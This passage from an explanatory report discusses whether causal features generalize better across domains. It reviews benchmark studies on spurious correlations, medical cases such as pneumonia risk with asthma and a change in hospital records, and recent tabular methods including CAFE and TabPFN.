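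Suppose that in a set of training photographs, the background matches the animal 95% of the time, and a classifier that looks only at the animal's shape is right 90% of the time. A classifier that follows the background beats it in training. If the background still matches 92% of the time in the new domain, the background classifier wins there as well. It loses only if the match rate falls below 90%, and at 20% it is wrong four times out of five. A benchmark with mild shifts therefore rewards the shortcut. (The linear example in an earlier section had a similar threshold, where an effect had to lose about 60% of its strength before ignoring it paid off.)

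In *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024) showed that a benchmark is a reliable test if the non-causal correlations reverse in the new domain or become much weaker relative to the noise. They also showed that benchmarks with such a reversal do not have a strong positive correlation between accuracy in the old and new domains. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) audited leading datasets and found that most still show this correlation, known as accuracy on the line. They recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, when building future benchmarks.

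Others had complained about this before. *Spawrious* (2023) gives the example of a satellite image dataset where the test images are only several years newer than the training images, and the correlations do not reverse between the two sets.

*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) supports the argument with an experiment that added artificial spurious correlations to clinical data and reversed them in the test domain. Methods designed to generalize to new domains beat ordinary training by a significant margin only when the correlation was so extreme that the ordinary model relied on it completely and did worse than chance. Even then, these methods did much worse than an ordinary model trained without the added correlation.

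Average accuracy can also hide failures within a test set. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs partly from chest tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosing the condition. In this report's terms, the tube is an unstable effect of the label rather than a spurious feature. If 80% of the patients with collapsed lungs already had tubes, a model that relied only on tubes would detect those cases but miss every untreated patient, the group that most needs a diagnosis.

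*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* searches widely used benchmarks for such groups and finds coherent subsets of the test data in which accuracy on the line breaks down. A search over many possible subsets will turn up some by chance, so the subsets are informative only if the pattern also holds for models that weren't used in the search.

The 16 tabular tasks show much the same pattern as these image benchmarks: the features that did best in the training domains also did best in the new one. By Salaudeen and colleagues' standard, this makes the tasks poor tests of whether a method can avoid spurious features. But Nastl and Hardt were asking whether avoiding such features helps in typical applications, and benchmarks selected because spurious features do harm cannot be used to estimate how often that harm occurs.

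Of the three replies, this one is the strongest defense of the theory, because it specifies when causal features should predict better, and the experiments with artificial reversals mostly confirm it. But it also implies that using the strict causal set protects against large shifts while lowering accuracy in the many domains where nothing reverses. That loss may be acceptable when a rare failure could kill someone, but much less so for a survey of voting habits.

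### Pneumonia risk and hospital records

Nastl and Hardt themselves mention two medical cases in which causal reasoning might help. In the 1990s, Gregory Cooper and colleagues trained models on pneumonia patients from 78 hospitals to find those at low risk of dying, whom doctors could treat at home. Rich Caruana and colleagues later pointed out that hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment lowered their death rate below that of other patients. A model trained on these records would predict a lower risk for patients with asthma, and doctors relying on it might send them home.

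Choosing only causal features would not prevent this mistake, because asthma affects the chance of survival both directly and through the treatment it triggers. Doctors need to know P(death | asthma, do(treat at home)), but the records give P(death | asthma) under the hospitals' usual policy. If asthmatic patients would have a 20% risk of death at home but 5% in intensive care, and all of them went to intensive care, the data would show only the 5%. A causal model shows that the risk at home is missing, but estimating it takes other data or medical knowledge.

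The second case is a change in record-keeping. Bret Nestor and colleagues trained models on intensive care records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. When the hospital's information system changed in 2008, models trained on the raw entries became much less accurate. Other models grouped the entries into clinical concepts, so that different measurements of the same bodily quantity counted as one feature. These models remained surprisingly robust.

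Nastl and Hardt say this may support causal modelling if the concepts reflect causal relationships. A simpler explanation is a domain shift in Storkey's sense, in which the patients stayed the same but the way of recording them changed. Grouping the entries puts old and new records on a common scale. Grouping doesn't remove effects of illness from the predictors, and a model that dropped vital signs because they are symptoms would probably do badly.

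Selecting features by their invariance has helped most clearly in the yeast experiment described earlier, where researchers deleted single genes. Deleting a gene is much closer to the theory's idea of an intervention than moving from one American state to another. Nastl and Hardt also cite promising results for causally motivated training on photographs of wild animals.

### Recent claims for tabular data

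Several newer methods use causal structure less rigidly. *CAFE* (2026) describes a system that automatically constructs new features from existing ones, guided by an approximate causal graph. On US census data, the system kept 91.4% to 95.2% of its original performance when the data changed from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. In two of these three shifts, the features constructed by a rival method that relies on correlations did worse than the raw features.

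This suggests that causal information can prevent some bad choices when a system invents features. It's weaker evidence that causal features are better than all features. The share of performance a model keeps is another measure of the drop between domains, and a model that is mediocre in both can score well on it. In a separate test, the system's performance fell only a quarter to a third as much as that of its strongest rivals. But the researchers had changed the data in ways designed to leave the causal mechanisms intact, and the theory already predicts success under those conditions.

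*Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) makes a stronger claim for a model that uses only the direct causes found by a causal discovery algorithm. The researchers trained it on patients aged 75 or under and report high accuracy on older patients. They also split the data by admission date, before and after 2014. They concede that the other variables may contain information the causal ones miss, and built a second version that uses all the variables.

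Another approach is to pretrain a model on artificial causal systems. Noah Hollmann and colleagues trained TabPFN, a neural network for tables, on millions of small artificial datasets, many generated from random structural causal models. It uses the labelled rows of a new table to predict the missing labels without further training. In 2025 the developers reported that a new version beat tuned tree-based models on datasets of up to 10,000 rows.

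This training does not make TabPFN a causal predictor. The label can come from anywhere in an artificial graph, so the features can include the label's causes, its effects and variables that share a cause with it. The labelled rows and the rows to predict come from the same distribution, so the network learns to use whatever predicts the label in that distribution. Given the pooled patient data from hospitals A and B, it should rely on the scanner mark as an ordinary model would.

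In 2024, Kai Helli and colleagues changed the artificial data so that the causal mechanisms drift over time, with a second causal model controlling the drift. The network can then use the dates of the labelled rows to estimate how relations are changing and how they will change next. On 18 artificial and real datasets, its accuracy was 74.4%, compared with 68.8% for the strongest alternative. It keeps non-causal features and learns how their relation to the label tends to change. A sudden change with no precedent in the dated rows, such as the new hospital information system in 2008, would be much harder to predict.
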